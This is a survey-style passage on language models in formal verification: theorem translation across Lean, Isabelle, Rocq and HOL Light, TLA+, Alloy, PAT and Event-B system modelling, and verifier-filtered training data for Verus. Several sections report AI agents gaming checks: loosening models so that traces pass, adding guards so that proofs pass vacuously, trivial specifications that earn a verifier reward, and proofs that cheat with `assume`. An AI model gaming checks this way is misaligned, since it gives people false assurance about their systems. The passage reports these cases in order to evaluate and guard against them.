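Models translated 17.6% of statements from Lean to Isabelle but only 4.3% from Isabelle to Lean. The theorems are the same in both directions, so the difference must come mostly from what the model had to write. Pooling all five models by target language gives this order:

| Target language | Statements accepted, of 5,850 | Proof files accepted, of 1,110 |
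|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 22.7% | 57 (5.1%) |
| Isabelle | 21.1% | 29 (2.6%) |
| Rocq | 16.5% | 49 (4.4%) |
| Lean | 6.8% | 34 (3.1%) |

HOL Light ranks first for statements because of GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 80.9% of statements translated into it. The other four models together succeeded on about 8%. HOL Light also raises GPT-5.5's overall score. In the nine directions with other targets, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 12%, compared with about 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

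The verifiers don't all demand the same thing, either. Here is one small statement in each language, with its proof left out:

```
theorem t (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by sorry          -- Lean
Lemma t : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n. Admitted.       (* Rocq *)
lemma t: "(n::nat) + 0 = n" sorry                    (* Isabelle *)
let t = `!n. n + 0 = n`;;                            (* HOL Light *)
```

The HOL Light version is just a quoted formula, which the system parses and checks for consistent types. If a model misspells `prime` as `primme`, HOL Light treats `primme` as a variable that could stand for any property, and accepts the formula. Isabelle does the same in the statement of a lemma, but Lean and Rocq reject the unknown name. Models often invent names, so accepting unknown names could account for some of Isabelle and HOL Light's lead in statements. Nobody has measured how much, because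 *ITPEval* checks meaning only in Lean.

This would also fit Isabelle's fall to last place for proofs, since a claim about an undefined property usually can't be proved. *ITPEval* offers another explanation, that Isabelle's structured proof style makes well-formed declarations easy to write but requires precise intermediate facts in proofs. Isabelle accepted 29 proof files and Lean accepted 34, so last place rests on very few files, and a statistical ranking in the same paper has the two tied.

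The models' strong results on Isabelle statements did not hold when the prompt changed. In a smaller experiment, the models translated 100 miniF2F problems from English into formal statements in all four languages at once. Rocq and HOL Light each accepted about a third of the statements, while Lean accepted 10.8% and Isabelle 8.6%.

The benchmark's logistic regression, fitted to all 27,840 results, estimates how much each feature of a task multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) when the other features stay the same. Compared with writing for Lean, writing for HOL Light multiplied the odds by about 10, and writing for Isabelle by about 7. Library files had less than a quarter of the odds of self-contained files with the same source length, so the libraries themselves do seem to matter.

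A shared logic mattered far less. Lean and Rocq both rest on a form of type theory, and Isabelle and HOL Light on higher-order logic, but translating within these pairs raised the odds of success by only about a fifth. The raw proof results show no benefit, with 3.2% accepted within the pairs and 4.1% across them. These estimates are rough. For example, the regression rates Rocq as easy a target as Lean, although Rocq accepted more than twice the share of statements. But the effect of shared logic is so much smaller than the others that better estimates would probably not change the conclusion.

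### Whether an accepted statement means the same thing

A verifier that accepts a statement with a placeholder proof has only confirmed that the statement is well formed. To test whether translations preserve the meaning, *ITPEval* compares each accepted Lean translation of a miniF2F problem with the reference version in Lean. A program tries to prove each version from the other, and the translation passes if both attempts succeed.

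Any two true theorems trivially imply each other, because a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the other theorem from scratch. The check therefore allows only a short list of simple proof steps and requires every proof to use the assumed statement. These restrictions make a pass meaningful, but they also make the check miss equivalences that need longer reasoning.

Of 322 accepted translations, 174 (54.0%) passed the check in both directions, 16 in only one, and 132 in neither. *ITPEval* includes among the failures 26 cases where the program had trouble extracting the theorem from the model's answer, a problem unrelated to the translation's meaning.

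*ITPEval* also shows three translations that failed in one direction. One expresses a five-digit number as a sum, while the reference uses a list of digits. Another combines several hypotheses into one. The paper acknowledges that both translations are correct.

The third translation is also equivalent to its reference, although the paper presents it as a real loss of meaning. The goal in the reference is to prove x − y = 14,238 in the integers. The goal in the translation is the same equation in the natural numbers, where Lean's subtraction stops at zero (3 − 5 is 0). This doesn't change the meaning, because a difference cut off at zero can't equal 14,238. The cut-off would matter for a claim such as x − y = 0, which in the natural numbers also holds whenever x is smaller than y.

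So 54.0% is a minimum for the share of accepted statements that match the reference, and the true share could be a good deal higher. Even as a minimum, it changes the ranking of the models:

| Model | All statements accepted | All proofs accepted | miniF2F statements accepted in Lean, of 948 | Of these, shown equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.1% | 10.5% | 29 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.1% | 1.5% | 84 | 37 |
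| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 5.1% | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.7% | 0.6% | 128 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 74 | 62 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks last on statements overall but ties for first on Lean statements that demonstrably match the reference. GPT-5.5, which ranks first overall, has only ten such statements in Lean. The first column is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model to write Lean specifications.

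### Results that seem to disagree

In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from miniCTX, where each theorem depends on earlier definitions and lemmas. The models were given each theorem's formal statement and had to prove it. They had 32 independent attempts in one version of the test and a single chain of up to 32 rounds in the other.

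In the chain, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 92% of the miniF2F problems and Claude Opus 4.7 proved 86% of the miniCTX problems. Gemini's score is 46 of only 50 problems, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. Another system, Seed Prover, had already saturated miniF2F in 2025, according to *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), a benchmark of HOL Light proofs about cryptographic code.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also tested in *ITPEval*, on problems from the same collection, but Lean accepted only 7 of its 948 statement translations. A model that can prove 46 out of 50 of these theorems in Lean knows the language well enough to state them.

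An older benchmark seems to put Rocq ahead. He, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *MATP-BENCH*, gave six models 1,056 geometry problems, each with a diagram and a description in English. The models had to write both the formal theorem and its proof. With ten attempts per problem, the average success rate was 12.2% in Rocq, 4.7% in Isabelle and 4.3% in Lean. (The averages in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its tables, but Rocq led for all six models.)

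These proofs may not be of the right theorems. The verifier checked only that each proof proved the theorem the model had written, and a model that leaves out a condition or misreads the diagram may write one that is easier to prove. To test for this, He and colleagues separately asked the models for the theorem alone and had GPT-4o compare it with a human-written version. Rocq came last, with 33.7% judged correct, against 45.2% in Lean and 43.5% in Isabelle. Rocq's lead in proofs could well consist partly of proofs of wrong theorems. He and colleagues suggest instead that Rocq has more mature tactics and a proof style that suits language models. Both explanations could be true, and the published figures aren't enough to separate them.

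### What could explain the differences

*ITPEval*'s data show that the result of a single attempt is noisy. The models it tested produced 169 accepted proof files. In 69 of those cases, the same model had failed to translate just the statements for the same theorem in the same direction. A complete proof file contains those statements, so the model must have been able to write them.

Still, the number of attempts can't explain the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At its rate of 7 successes in 948, even 32 independent attempts per problem would solve at most about 21% of the problems. In Klingner and colleagues' test, the same model reached 86% with 32 independent attempts, on what should be the harder task. The number of attempts also doesn't explain why Rocq led in *MATP-BENCH*, since it was also first with one attempt and with five.

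**Task type** is probably the biggest factor. Klingner and colleagues supplied the theorem and told the models to assume that all of Mathlib was loaded. Their software then extracted the proof from the answer, looking in several places if the formatting was wrong. In *ITPEval*, the model had to write the whole file, including its imports, and return only code. An outdated import or a stray line of explanation could make Lean reject a valid statement. The experiment that asked for all four languages at once supports this. Accepted Lean statements rose from 24 out of 500 when the prompt asked for Lean alone to 53 when it asked for all four, with the same theorems, models and English source.

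The setup makes a large difference in Rocq as well. To translate miniF2F into Rocq, *MiniF2F in Rocq* (Viennot, Baudart and colleagues, 2025) gave models the English, Lean and Isabelle versions of each problem. Simple prompts, tried with four models in turn, produced valid Rocq statements for 68% of the 488 problems. Feeding back error messages, adding advice on common mistakes and allowing up to 24 attempts raised the total to 478, or 98%. In *ITPEval*, much newer models managed between 15% and 19% on a single attempt, depending on the source language.

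An expert then compared 50 of these Rocq statements with the Lean originals and found six that differed, but all six were still correct formal versions of the English. This is another reason to be careful with equivalence checks, because one problem can have several faithful statements that aren't equivalent.

**Dependence on context.** A high score on miniF2F doesn't carry over to every kind of Lean work. In Klingner and colleagues' test, provers built specially for Lean did reasonably well on miniF2F, but on miniCTX they trailed the weakest general model by more than 20 points with 32 independent attempts. Syntax errors rose from 8.0% of failures on miniF2F to 18.7% on miniCTX, and references to things that don't exist rose from 5.6% to 9.3%. *VeriSoftBench* found the same weakness in verification projects, which define most of their own terms. The miniCTX results are therefore more relevant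 to assurance work, although newer models have probably seen some of the proofs, because many lemmas in the sample are now in Mathlib.

**Tools.** A better interface to the verifier can matter more than the choice of language. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, working in Rocq, solved 54% of miniF2F's test problems when it could only compile files and 88% when it had tools designed for agents. That 34-point difference is about twice the gap between the best and worst target languages for statements in *ITPEval*.

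**Version drift.** Lean and Mathlib change quickly, so models learn from code that no longer compiles. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of Lean projects that AI agents maintain, reports that one upgrade broke 100 of its 143 projects. When contributors rename a definition or theorem in Mathlib, the old name keeps working for several months and produces a warning, but *Growing Mathlib* (2025) explains that renamed files are harder to handle. If a model imports a file under its old name, its whole answer may therefore fail to compile.

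Short statements are less likely than whole projects to break when Lean or Mathlib changes. *FormalRx* (2026) tried to compile 70,832 deliberately altered statements under Lean 4.24, and 80% succeeded. Many of the failures came from outdated notation, such as the old way of writing a sum or an absolute value. *DRIFT* (2025), however, found that nearly all of the reference statements in miniF2F compiled under Lean 4.18, although its search component had learned from a much older Mathlib. Version changes could well explain why a model fails on some of the longer library files in *ITPEval*, but they can hardly explain 941 rejections out of 948 on short competition problems.

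Different versions of a dataset also make scores from different papers harder to compare, since two scores on "miniF2F" may not refer to the same statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that corrected and uncorrected versions of popular Lean datasets are in circulation, and that papers rarely state which one they used.

Models have almost certainly seen miniF2F during training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed a single number or symbol in the English version of a problem and asked models to translate the edited text into Lean. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations of edited miniF2F problems that clearly followed one version or the other, about 77% followed the original. The model may have remembered the problem, or it may have noticed that the edited version was false and corrected it. Either is a problem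 for someone who wants a faithful translation of a specification.

Contamination may therefore have raised the 92% in Lean, but it doesn't explain the order of the languages in *ITPEval*. The Lean versions of miniF2F are older and more widely used than the Rocq version, which dates only from 2025. If memorization had determined the order, Rocq should have come last for statements, but Lean did.

### What a first attempt reveals about a language

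*ITPEval* uses the same theorems in each language, so easier mathematics can't explain why a model does much better in one than in another. It can therefore show that a particular model, given a particular prompt, writes acceptable first drafts more often in one language. That is useful to someone who has to work without a verifier in the loop, or who pays for every extra attempt. The finding that library files are harder than self-contained ones is also fairly secure, since it holds for all five models.

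The ranking of the languages is much less certain. It changes with the model and the prompt, and it differs between statements and proofs. It also depends on what each verifier accepts and how long it may run. The *ITPEval* dataset page lists time limits per file of 60 seconds in Lean and Rocq, 120 in Isabelle and 300 in HOL Light. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, treats the prover, its library and the tools around it as a single environment that determines what a model can do. A test without tools measures only part of that environment, and that part matters less as agents improve.

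Matching the tasks across languages also doesn't help when nearly every answer fails. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is otherwise an excellent comparison for assurance. It uses 600 proof obligations from verified programs, half of them from real C code such as the Linux scheduler. Experts wrote about 800 translation rules for each of Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, so no model could distort the statements. But the best prover solved only 2.08% on its first attempt, which leaves almost no room for scores to differ between languages.

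## Models of systems in TLA+, Alloy, PAT and Event-B

A system model is a formal description of how a design or running software behaves. In a vericoding task, a language model is given a specification and must write code that satisfies it. In system modelling, it writes the description itself, so its answer can parse, run and satisfy every stated property while describing the wrong system. Recent language models rarely make syntax errors in TLA+, but they often describe the system's behaviour incorrectly.

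### A spinlock in TLA+

A spinlock is a lock that waiting threads try to take again and again until it is free. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, use one from Asterinas, an operating system in Rust, as the simplest system in their benchmark. The code relies on one atomic instruction, which checks whether the lock is free and takes it if so, leaving no gap in which another thread could act. A TLA+ model of such a lock might look like this:

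```tla
CONSTANT Threads
VARIABLES lock, pc

Init == lock = FALSE /\ pc = [t \in Threads |-> "idle"]

Try(t) ==
  /\ pc[t] \in {"idle", "waiting"}
  /\ IF lock
       THEN lock' = lock /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "waiting"]
       ELSE lock' = TRUE /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "holding"]

Release(t) ==
  /\ pc[t] = "holding"
  /\ lock' = FALSE
  /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "idle"]

Next == \E t \in Threads : Try(t) \/ Release(t)

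MutualExclusion ==
  \A t, u \in Threads :
    (pc[t] = "holding" /\ pc[u] = "holding") => t = u
```

The variable `pc` records what each thread is doing, and a prime marks a variable's value after a step. In the initial state, `Init`, the lock is free and every thread is idle. `Next` lets any thread try to acquire the lock, and lets a thread that holds the lock release it. The invariant `MutualExclusion` requires that two threads never hold the lock at once. With two threads there are seven reachable states, and none breaks the invariant.

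Now suppose the author forgets `Release(t)` in `Next`. The text no longer models the Asterinas lock, but it still parses and runs. Mutual exclusion still holds, because the first thread to take the lock keeps it forever. The model checker, TLC, doesn't report a deadlock either, because the other thread can keep trying to take the lock.

The author could also split `Try` into one step that reads the lock and another that takes it. Two threads could then both find the lock free and both take it. TLC would report a violation that cannot happen in the real code, where one atomic instruction reads and takes the lock.

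A liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens, can catch the missing release. Here, every thread must eventually release the lock it has taken. The property needs a fairness condition, since otherwise the thread holding the lock might never take another step. Language models handle this kind of reasoning badly. In 2025 tests by Cheng and colleagues, system models written by language models violated 8.3% of safety properties, which forbid bad states, and 41.9% of liveness properties. Missing or wrong fairness conditions were a significant cause.

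### Why two sets of TLA+ results seem to disagree

Bisharat and colleagues, at Loyola University Chicago, tested 30 language models on English descriptions from public TLA+ examples. In their headline results, 26.6% of answers passed the parser and 8.6% passed TLC. A May 2026 article published by SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, reports very different results from a rerun of SysMoBench. Eleven leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on conformance to real code and 41% on invariants.

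Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of language models. The 26.6% is an average over 25 open-weight models, the smallest with about a billion parameters. Each had one attempt at each of 26 test items and saw no error messages. The best of them, Qwen3-30B, produced output that parsed for 23 items (88.5%). Bisharat and colleagues also ran five proprietary models. GPT-5's output parsed for all 26 items and Claude Sonnet 4.5's for 24. The two sources therefore agree on how well the strongest language models handle syntax.

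The 8.6% is harder to interpret because it comes from a different prompt. The prompt behind the 26.6% contained three worked examples, and the one behind the 8.6% also gave instructions about each part of a specification in turn. With the other three prompts, including the one with only worked examples, none of the 1,950 answers from open models passed TLC.

Those zeros are weak evidence about the language models. Bisharat and colleagues attribute them to modules that TLC couldn't find and to conflicts over the directories where it stores states. Given the plain examples, Qwen3-30B produced output that parsed on 23 items but passed TLC on none. Given the step-by-step instructions, its output parsed on only 11 but passed TLC on 10 of them. In a companion experiment, GPT-5 had the same plain examples and passed TLC on 7 of 26. The step-by-step prompt may well have helped, but with so many failures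 in the test setup, it's unclear how much.

The syntax errors themselves are more informative. About half of the rejected answers were malformed somewhere in the body of the module, and many of the mistakes had a recognisable origin:

- mathematical symbols such as ∧, where the parser expected `/\`
- semicolons, as in C or Java, in up to 12.6% of files, depending on the prompt
- Markdown code marks and fragments of the language model's own reasoning
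- answers far longer or shorter than the task required
- a missing line of equals signs at the end of the module, in at least 243 files written from the step-by-step prompt

Bisharat and colleagues point out that a short clean-up script could repair several of these. A language model given the parser's messages would probably fix most of them itself.

Models specialised in code did poorly. CodeLLaMA, DeepSeek-Coder and Granite each produced output that parsed for at most 5 of the 26 items, whatever the prompt. Bisharat and colleagues attribute this to negative transfer, in which habits from mainstream programming languages interfere. But these models were also small, and some were old, so the comparison can't separate the effect of specialisation from that of general ability. In the group's next benchmark, the code-specialised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did slightly better than Llama 3.3 70B, a larger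 general model, with 29% of its answers parsing compared with 23% of Llama's.

### What passing the model checker is worth

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) fixes many of the problems with the earlier test. It includes a working configuration file for each of 100 specifications. The file gives TLC the values of the constants and the names of the properties to check. Six language models each had one attempt per specification, working from an English description.

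| *TLA+-Bench*, July 2026, one attempt | Passed the parser | Passed TLC | Passed TLC when given the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 16% | 26% |
| Three frontier models combined | 80% | 10% | 18.7% |

The three frontier models were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. GPT-5's output parsed most often, at 89%, but passed TLC only 4% of the time. Output from the three open models passed at most 1% of the time.

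Mismatched names caused 64% of the frontier models' failures. In one example, the configuration file refers to the main formula of an hour clock as `HC`, but the language model named it `Spec` and added a constant for the hours that the file doesn't define. TLC therefore couldn't run the specification, however well it described the clock. The low scores partly reflect how well the models guessed names. But even with the names supplied, Opus 4.5 failed on nearly three quarters of the specifications.

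However, a language model can pass with a property that rules out almost nothing, because the configuration file only names the property and the language model writes its definition. Bisharat and colleagues examined the 30 passes by the three frontier models in *TLA+-Bench*. Nine of the system models never left their initial state, and another nine checked only that the variables had values of the right type. That leaves 12 meaningful passes in 300 attempts, or 4%.

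They also report a rate of 1.7% from a stricter test, but the 4% figure is more useful. The stricter test replaces each safety invariant with `TRUE`, runs TLC again, and counts the original pass as meaningful only if the new run fails. This criterion is strange because weakening an invariant that held in every reachable state can't create a violation, so a failure must come from some other use of the same formula.

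Empty passes matter even more if a model is rewarded for passing. *TLA-Prover* (2026), which describes a model trained with TLC's verdict as the reward, warns that trivial specifications can earn it.

### Comparing a system model with the running code

SysMoBench avoids much of this problem by testing system models against real software and against properties that somebody else wrote. Its 11 systems range from the spinlock, at 213 lines of Rust, to the leader election of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed systems, at 5,360 lines of Java. In the basic version of the task, the language model receives the source code and a list of the actions to include and leave out. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues ran each language model five times, allowed up to three rounds of repair, and kept the best result. They scored it in four phases:

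1. **Syntax.** The parser checks the module. If it fails as a whole, individually valid actions can still earn up to half the marks.
2. **Runtime.** TLC explores the system model, and the score is the share of actions that it reaches without an error.
3. **Conformance.** Recordings of the real system show whether its behaviour is possible in the system model.
4. **Invariants.** TLC checks safety and liveness properties that the benchmark's makers chose and the author of the system model never saw. A separate language model adapts them to its variable names.

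Most other tests do not check conformance. Researchers add logging to the software, run it and record its states and actions as a trace. In the 2026 rerun, they then use a method they call transition validation, which splits each trace into windows containing a state, the action that followed and the next state. TLC checks each window separately to see whether the system model's version of the action can lead from the first state to the second.

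For the spinlock, one window might start with thread A holding the lock and end with the lock free. The version without `Release` satisfies mutual exclusion but fails this window. Since the windows are independent, one faulty action doesn't hide the results for the other actions, and the author learns which action is wrong.

The 2025 results for Etcd show that a system model can satisfy most of its invariants without matching the code. Etcd is a key-value store whose servers use the Raft protocol to agree on a shared log of operations. In a version of the task where Claude Sonnet 4 translated the code statement by statement, its model satisfied 92% of the invariants but conformed to the code on only 15% of the code's actions.

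Syntax was still an obstacle on Etcd then. GPT-5's output did not parse in the basic version of this task, although it parsed for all 26 of the Loyola group's descriptions. A review on the blog emptysqua.re, by someone who writes TLA+ specifications, suggests that reading thousands of lines of code makes language models worse at TLA+ syntax. GPT-5's two results fit that explanation, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

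According to SIGOPS, syntax was mostly no longer a problem by May 2026. On the simple locks, nearly every language model scored well in all four phases. On Etcd and other distributed systems, some system models still didn't run, and those that did scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and invariants. The average invariant score ranged from 16% for the weakest language model to 81% for Gemini 3.1.

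### How a vote map became a growing set

Two errors in Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper show what low conformance means in practice. During an election, each server keeps a map from the other servers to their latest votes. A new vote from a server replaces its old one. Sonnet modelled the map as a set that keeps old votes when new ones are added.

Suppose there are three servers. Server 1 votes for server 2, and server 2 votes for itself, then switches to server 3. ZooKeeper counts one vote for server 2. A model that counts the entries in Sonnet's set gets two, which is a majority of three, so it can elect server 2 even though only server 1 still supports it. TLC might then report an election bug that exists only in the system model.

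The other error leaves real behaviour out of the model. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later election round, it first advances its own round number and then handles the message. Sonnet replaced these two steps with a precondition that the message's round must not be later than the server's own. A server in round 1 of the model can therefore never handle a message from round 2, which happens in every real election, according to the SIGOPS article.

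For assurance, leaving out behaviour the system has is more dangerous than adding behaviour it doesn't have. Extra states tend to cause false alarms, which somebody will investigate. If states are missing, TLC never checks them, so an invariant can hold in the model even though the system violates it.

The Specula team's SIGOPS article traces both errors to "textbook modeling", in which a language model follows a familiar template instead of the code. The team noticed the problem when it asked Claude to specify Etcd's version of Raft. Claude's answer looked polished but was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little about Etcd in it.

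Recitation plausibly explains some failures. Cheng and colleagues had already seen language models imitate classic TLA+ specifications, and on Etcd, statement-by-statement translation worked better than free modelling. But recitation can't explain every failure. The language models also did poorly in 2025 on programs produced by the PGo compiler, which Cheng and colleagues blame on repetitive code and uninformative variable names.

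If this account is right, language models learn to write valid TLA+ from public examples, but they can also repeat a well-known example when the real system differs from it. Training on more text in a formal language would then improve syntax scores without necessarily making the system models more faithful.

### Alloy and PAT

There is much less evidence on other modelling languages. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 34 papers published up to April 2026 and found only seven in which language models generated formal models for model checking. Across all 34 papers, language models were generally good at syntax and repair but weak on meaning.

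In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues extended SysMoBench to Alloy and PAT. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on only the spinlock, with three attempts each. In PAT, all four scored 0% in every phase. In Alloy, GPT-5 produced one model that passed the syntax check but scored 0% on runtime, and the other three LLMs scored 0% in every phase. All four had scored 100% on syntax and runtime for the same spinlock in TLA+.

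The errors suggest that the language models were unfamiliar with PAT and Alloy. In PAT, they borrowed notation from C and from Promela and PRISM, the input languages of two other model checkers. In Alloy, they referred to types they had never declared. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models have been trained on too little of either language.

The same appendix contains much better results for Alloy and PAT. On a benchmark of 38 faulty Alloy models, Claude Sonnet 4 repaired all 38 and GPT-5 repaired 30. The same four language models also generated PAT models from English descriptions, with the chance to fix their errors. Three of them produced code that compiled 84.6% of the time, and Sonnet 4's PAT models passed every check in 80.8% of cases.

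These tasks were easier than those in SysMoBench. The PAT models had a median of 45 lines, against 219 for SysMoBench's system models, and the repair task started from an existing Alloy model. Still, a language model that repairs all 38 Alloy models can clearly handle some Alloy. The zeros show that the four language models couldn't turn this operating-system code into Alloy or PAT in three tries.

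An older language model did better on ordinary application code. Rashid and Malik (2026), in *LLM2Alloy*, report that GPT-4o wrote syntactically valid Alloy in every run for two Python libraries, from prompts of a few lines. (The procedure they describe doesn't include running Alloy's own analyser, so this is weaker evidence than a parser's verdict.)

Their more interesting result came from Flipper, a library for switching software features on and off. Every feature is supposed to have a unique name, but Flipper's code never checks this. GPT-4o wrote uniqueness as a condition to test when it worked from the documentation, and the resulting test exposed the bug. When it worked from the code, it wrote uniqueness as an assumption, and no test failed. A system model based only on the code won't reliably show where the code departs from its requirements.

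### Proofs and behaviour in Event-B

An Event-B model consists of variables, invariants and events. Each event has a guard, which determines when it can happen, and actions that change the variables. The tools generate proof obligations, such as showing that every event preserves every invariant. These obligations give a language model more detailed feedback than a model checker does, but also another way to fail.

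In *Event-B Agent*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes an Event-B model in stages and revises it when a proof fails. They tested it with GPT-5 on 27 systems, from textbook algorithms to real-world designs. The agent proved 97.9% of the proof obligations, and it both formalised and fully proved 93.8% of the requirements. GPT-5 with automatic provers but no agent reached 89.2% and 69.0%. The agent took 74 minutes per system on average. The requirement scores depend partly on GPT-5's own labels for which part of a model expresses which requirement, so they may be somewhat too high.

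One of the paper's examples shows why passing model checking isn't enough. Asked to model a search for the smallest value of a function, PAT-Agent, a rival system adapted to Event-B, wrote a model that passed but could finish only if the smallest value was 3.

Largely the same group later found that proofs don't prevent this kind of error either. In *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran four methods on the same 27 systems with a smaller language model, GPT-5.4 mini. They also measured conformance, using traces from human-written reference models.

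| Event-B, 27 systems, GPT-5.4 mini, September 2026 | Syntax | Requirements fulfilled | Trace conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 94.4% | 77.8% | 62.9% |
| PAT-Agent | 98.1% | 75.7% | 30.2% |
| Event-B Agent | 86.3% | 94.1% | 48.7% |
| ProGS, the group's new method | 94.4% | 90.3% | 69.7% |

Event-B Agent fulfilled far more requirements than the basic agent but matched the reference behaviour less often. The paper's example is selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element and moves it to the front. Event-B Agent couldn't prove that the sorted part stays sorted, so it added guards to the event that moves the element. The guards require the smallest element to be at the front already. The proof then succeeds because the model gets stuck on any list that isn't already in order.

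ProGS avoids some of this damage by first arranging the events in a tree of cases and checking that the cases under each branch leave nothing out. When a proof fails, it repairs the related cases together.

The syntax column is also relevant to the zeros for PAT. Event-B is not a mainstream language, but a small language model with a basic agent wrote valid Event-B more than 94% of the time. Wang and colleagues gave it documentation of the syntax and fed compiler errors back to it. Unfamiliar syntax seems easy to fix this way. However, none of the four methods got conformance above 70%.

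### What agents changed

Specula gives a general coding agent the tools and procedures to build TLA+ models of real software. According to the SIGOPS article, it achieves full conformance and invariant scores on SysMoBench, while leading language models without such tools average less than half.

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) shares eight of its nine authors with SysMoBench, the benchmark used to test it. Specula improves its models using trace validation and model checking, the same kinds of check that SysMoBench uses for scoring. This is a sensible way to build a system model, but it makes a perfect score less surprising.

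Specula first collects the properties the system should satisfy and has to cite evidence for each one from the code, its documentation or its history, which helps keep it from reciting textbook properties. In textbook Raft, for example, an entry counts as committed only when a majority of servers have it in durable storage, but MongoDB can be set to report it as committed once a majority have it in memory. Specula found this in the revision history and wrote a weaker invariant to match.

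The agent then writes a system model, adds logging to the code, and changes the model until it accepts the recorded traces. On their own, agents tend to overfit at this stage by making the model too permissive. In Kudu, a database that also uses Raft, a server that receives new log entries should delete its own later entries only if they conflict. The agent changed its model so that the server always deleted them. Every trace passed, but TLC then found that a delayed message could delete a committed entry, which Raft forbids. Checking against traces only reveals where a model excludes real behaviour, so invariants are needed to catch models that allow too much.

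When TLC finds a violation in the finished model, Specula tries to reproduce it in the real software. With Claude Opus 4.8 as its default language model, it found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. It found 49 of the 249 while reading and modelling the code, before any model checking. Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 of the bugs when they published the Specula paper in July 2026, and developers had confirmed 68. These confirmations are stronger evidence than the benchmark score because the developers had no part in designing the test.

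The bugs also partly address an objection to SysMoBench. The reviewer at emptysqua.re, who discloses having worked with two of the benchmark's authors, found its instructions surprisingly detailed. For Etcd, they list the actions and message types to include, and someone had already cut the code to 2,159 relevant lines. The reviewer argues that a person who had got that far would have done most of the work. Specula selects what to model itself, in systems of up to 95,000 lines.

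Another objection in the same review, that a trace shows only what the software did in one run, also applies to Specula. Even if the system model accepts all the traces and TLC finds no violation in the states it explores, the software may still do things that nobody recorded and the model leaves out. In one SysMoBench run, the traces of an Asterinas lock never included one of the lock's actions, so they could not be used to check that part of the model.

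This matters more for showing that there are no bugs than for finding them. If a faulty system model causes a false alarm, the attempt to reproduce the bug in the real software will normally fail, and only time is lost. A clean result isn't checked in this way, so anyone who wants to use it as assurance has to know which actions the traces covered and what the model leaves out.

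## Training on examples that a verifier has checked

Many of the mistakes that models make in Verus, PAT and Alloy seem to come from unfamiliarity with the languages, which more training text should fix. People won't write enough of it soon. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* predicts that verified Verus code will stay below a million lines for the next couple of years, too little to train a model. Researchers have therefore begun to generate training text with models. A model writes programs and proofs, a verifier rejects the faulty ones, and the model trains on the rest.

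### The generate-check-retrain loop

Versions differ, but the loop usually runs like this:

1. Collect a seed, which is a small set of verified programs, and fine-tune a model on it. (Fine-tuning means continuing an existing model's training on new examples.)
2. Have the model write a large number of candidate programs with specifications and proofs.
3. Remove near-duplicates.
4. Run the verifier on the remaining candidates, and reject any that cheat, for instance with `assume`.
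5. Add the accepted programs to the training set.
6. Give the model each rejected program with the verifier's error messages and ask for a correction. If the verifier accepts the correction, add the pair to the training set as an example of repair.
7. Fine-tune a model on the larger set and return to step 2. Stop when nearly all new candidates repeat old ones.

A verifier only accepts programs that meet their specifications on every input. In Python, a loop like this would slowly fill the training set with programs that pass their tests but contain bugs. With a verifier, the model can start out bad at the language. If it gets one program in ten right, the other nine waste computing time but stay out of the training set. The loop can therefore use computing time to produce training text for a language that has little written by humans.

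SAFE, an earlier system for Verus, started with about 21,000 small Rust programs from a public collection and had a model write proofs for them over several rounds. About 10,000 ended up verified. However many rounds SAFE ran, it could never produce more verified programs than it had programs to begin with. (AlphaVerus, which translates Dafny programs into Verus, has the same limit and started with only 247.)

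### From 10,000 verified Rust programs to 6.9 million

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* introduces VeruSyn, a pipeline that removes this limit by having the model write the programs too. Its developers first fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 10,000 verified programs and 15,000 repair examples from SAFE's data. Each training prompt ended with a Rust program for the model to verify. The developers then gave the model the same prompt without the program, and it generated a new Rust program, then a version of that program with a proof.

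Without further guidance, the model mostly wrote small programs centred on loops, like those it had already seen. Loop invariants appear in 46% of SAFE's programs but in fewer than 10% of the tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench, a benchmark taken from real verified systems. To get more variety, Verus experts wrote nearly 1,000 short programs, each showing one point from the Verus tutorial, and the model wrote 2,000 variations on each. The experts then added programs for features that were still rare, and in the second round the model wrote 4,000 variations on each program.

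| VeruSyn's generated programs, in millions | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 8.4 | 34.8 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| Verified, some after one repair | 1.3 | 6.4 |

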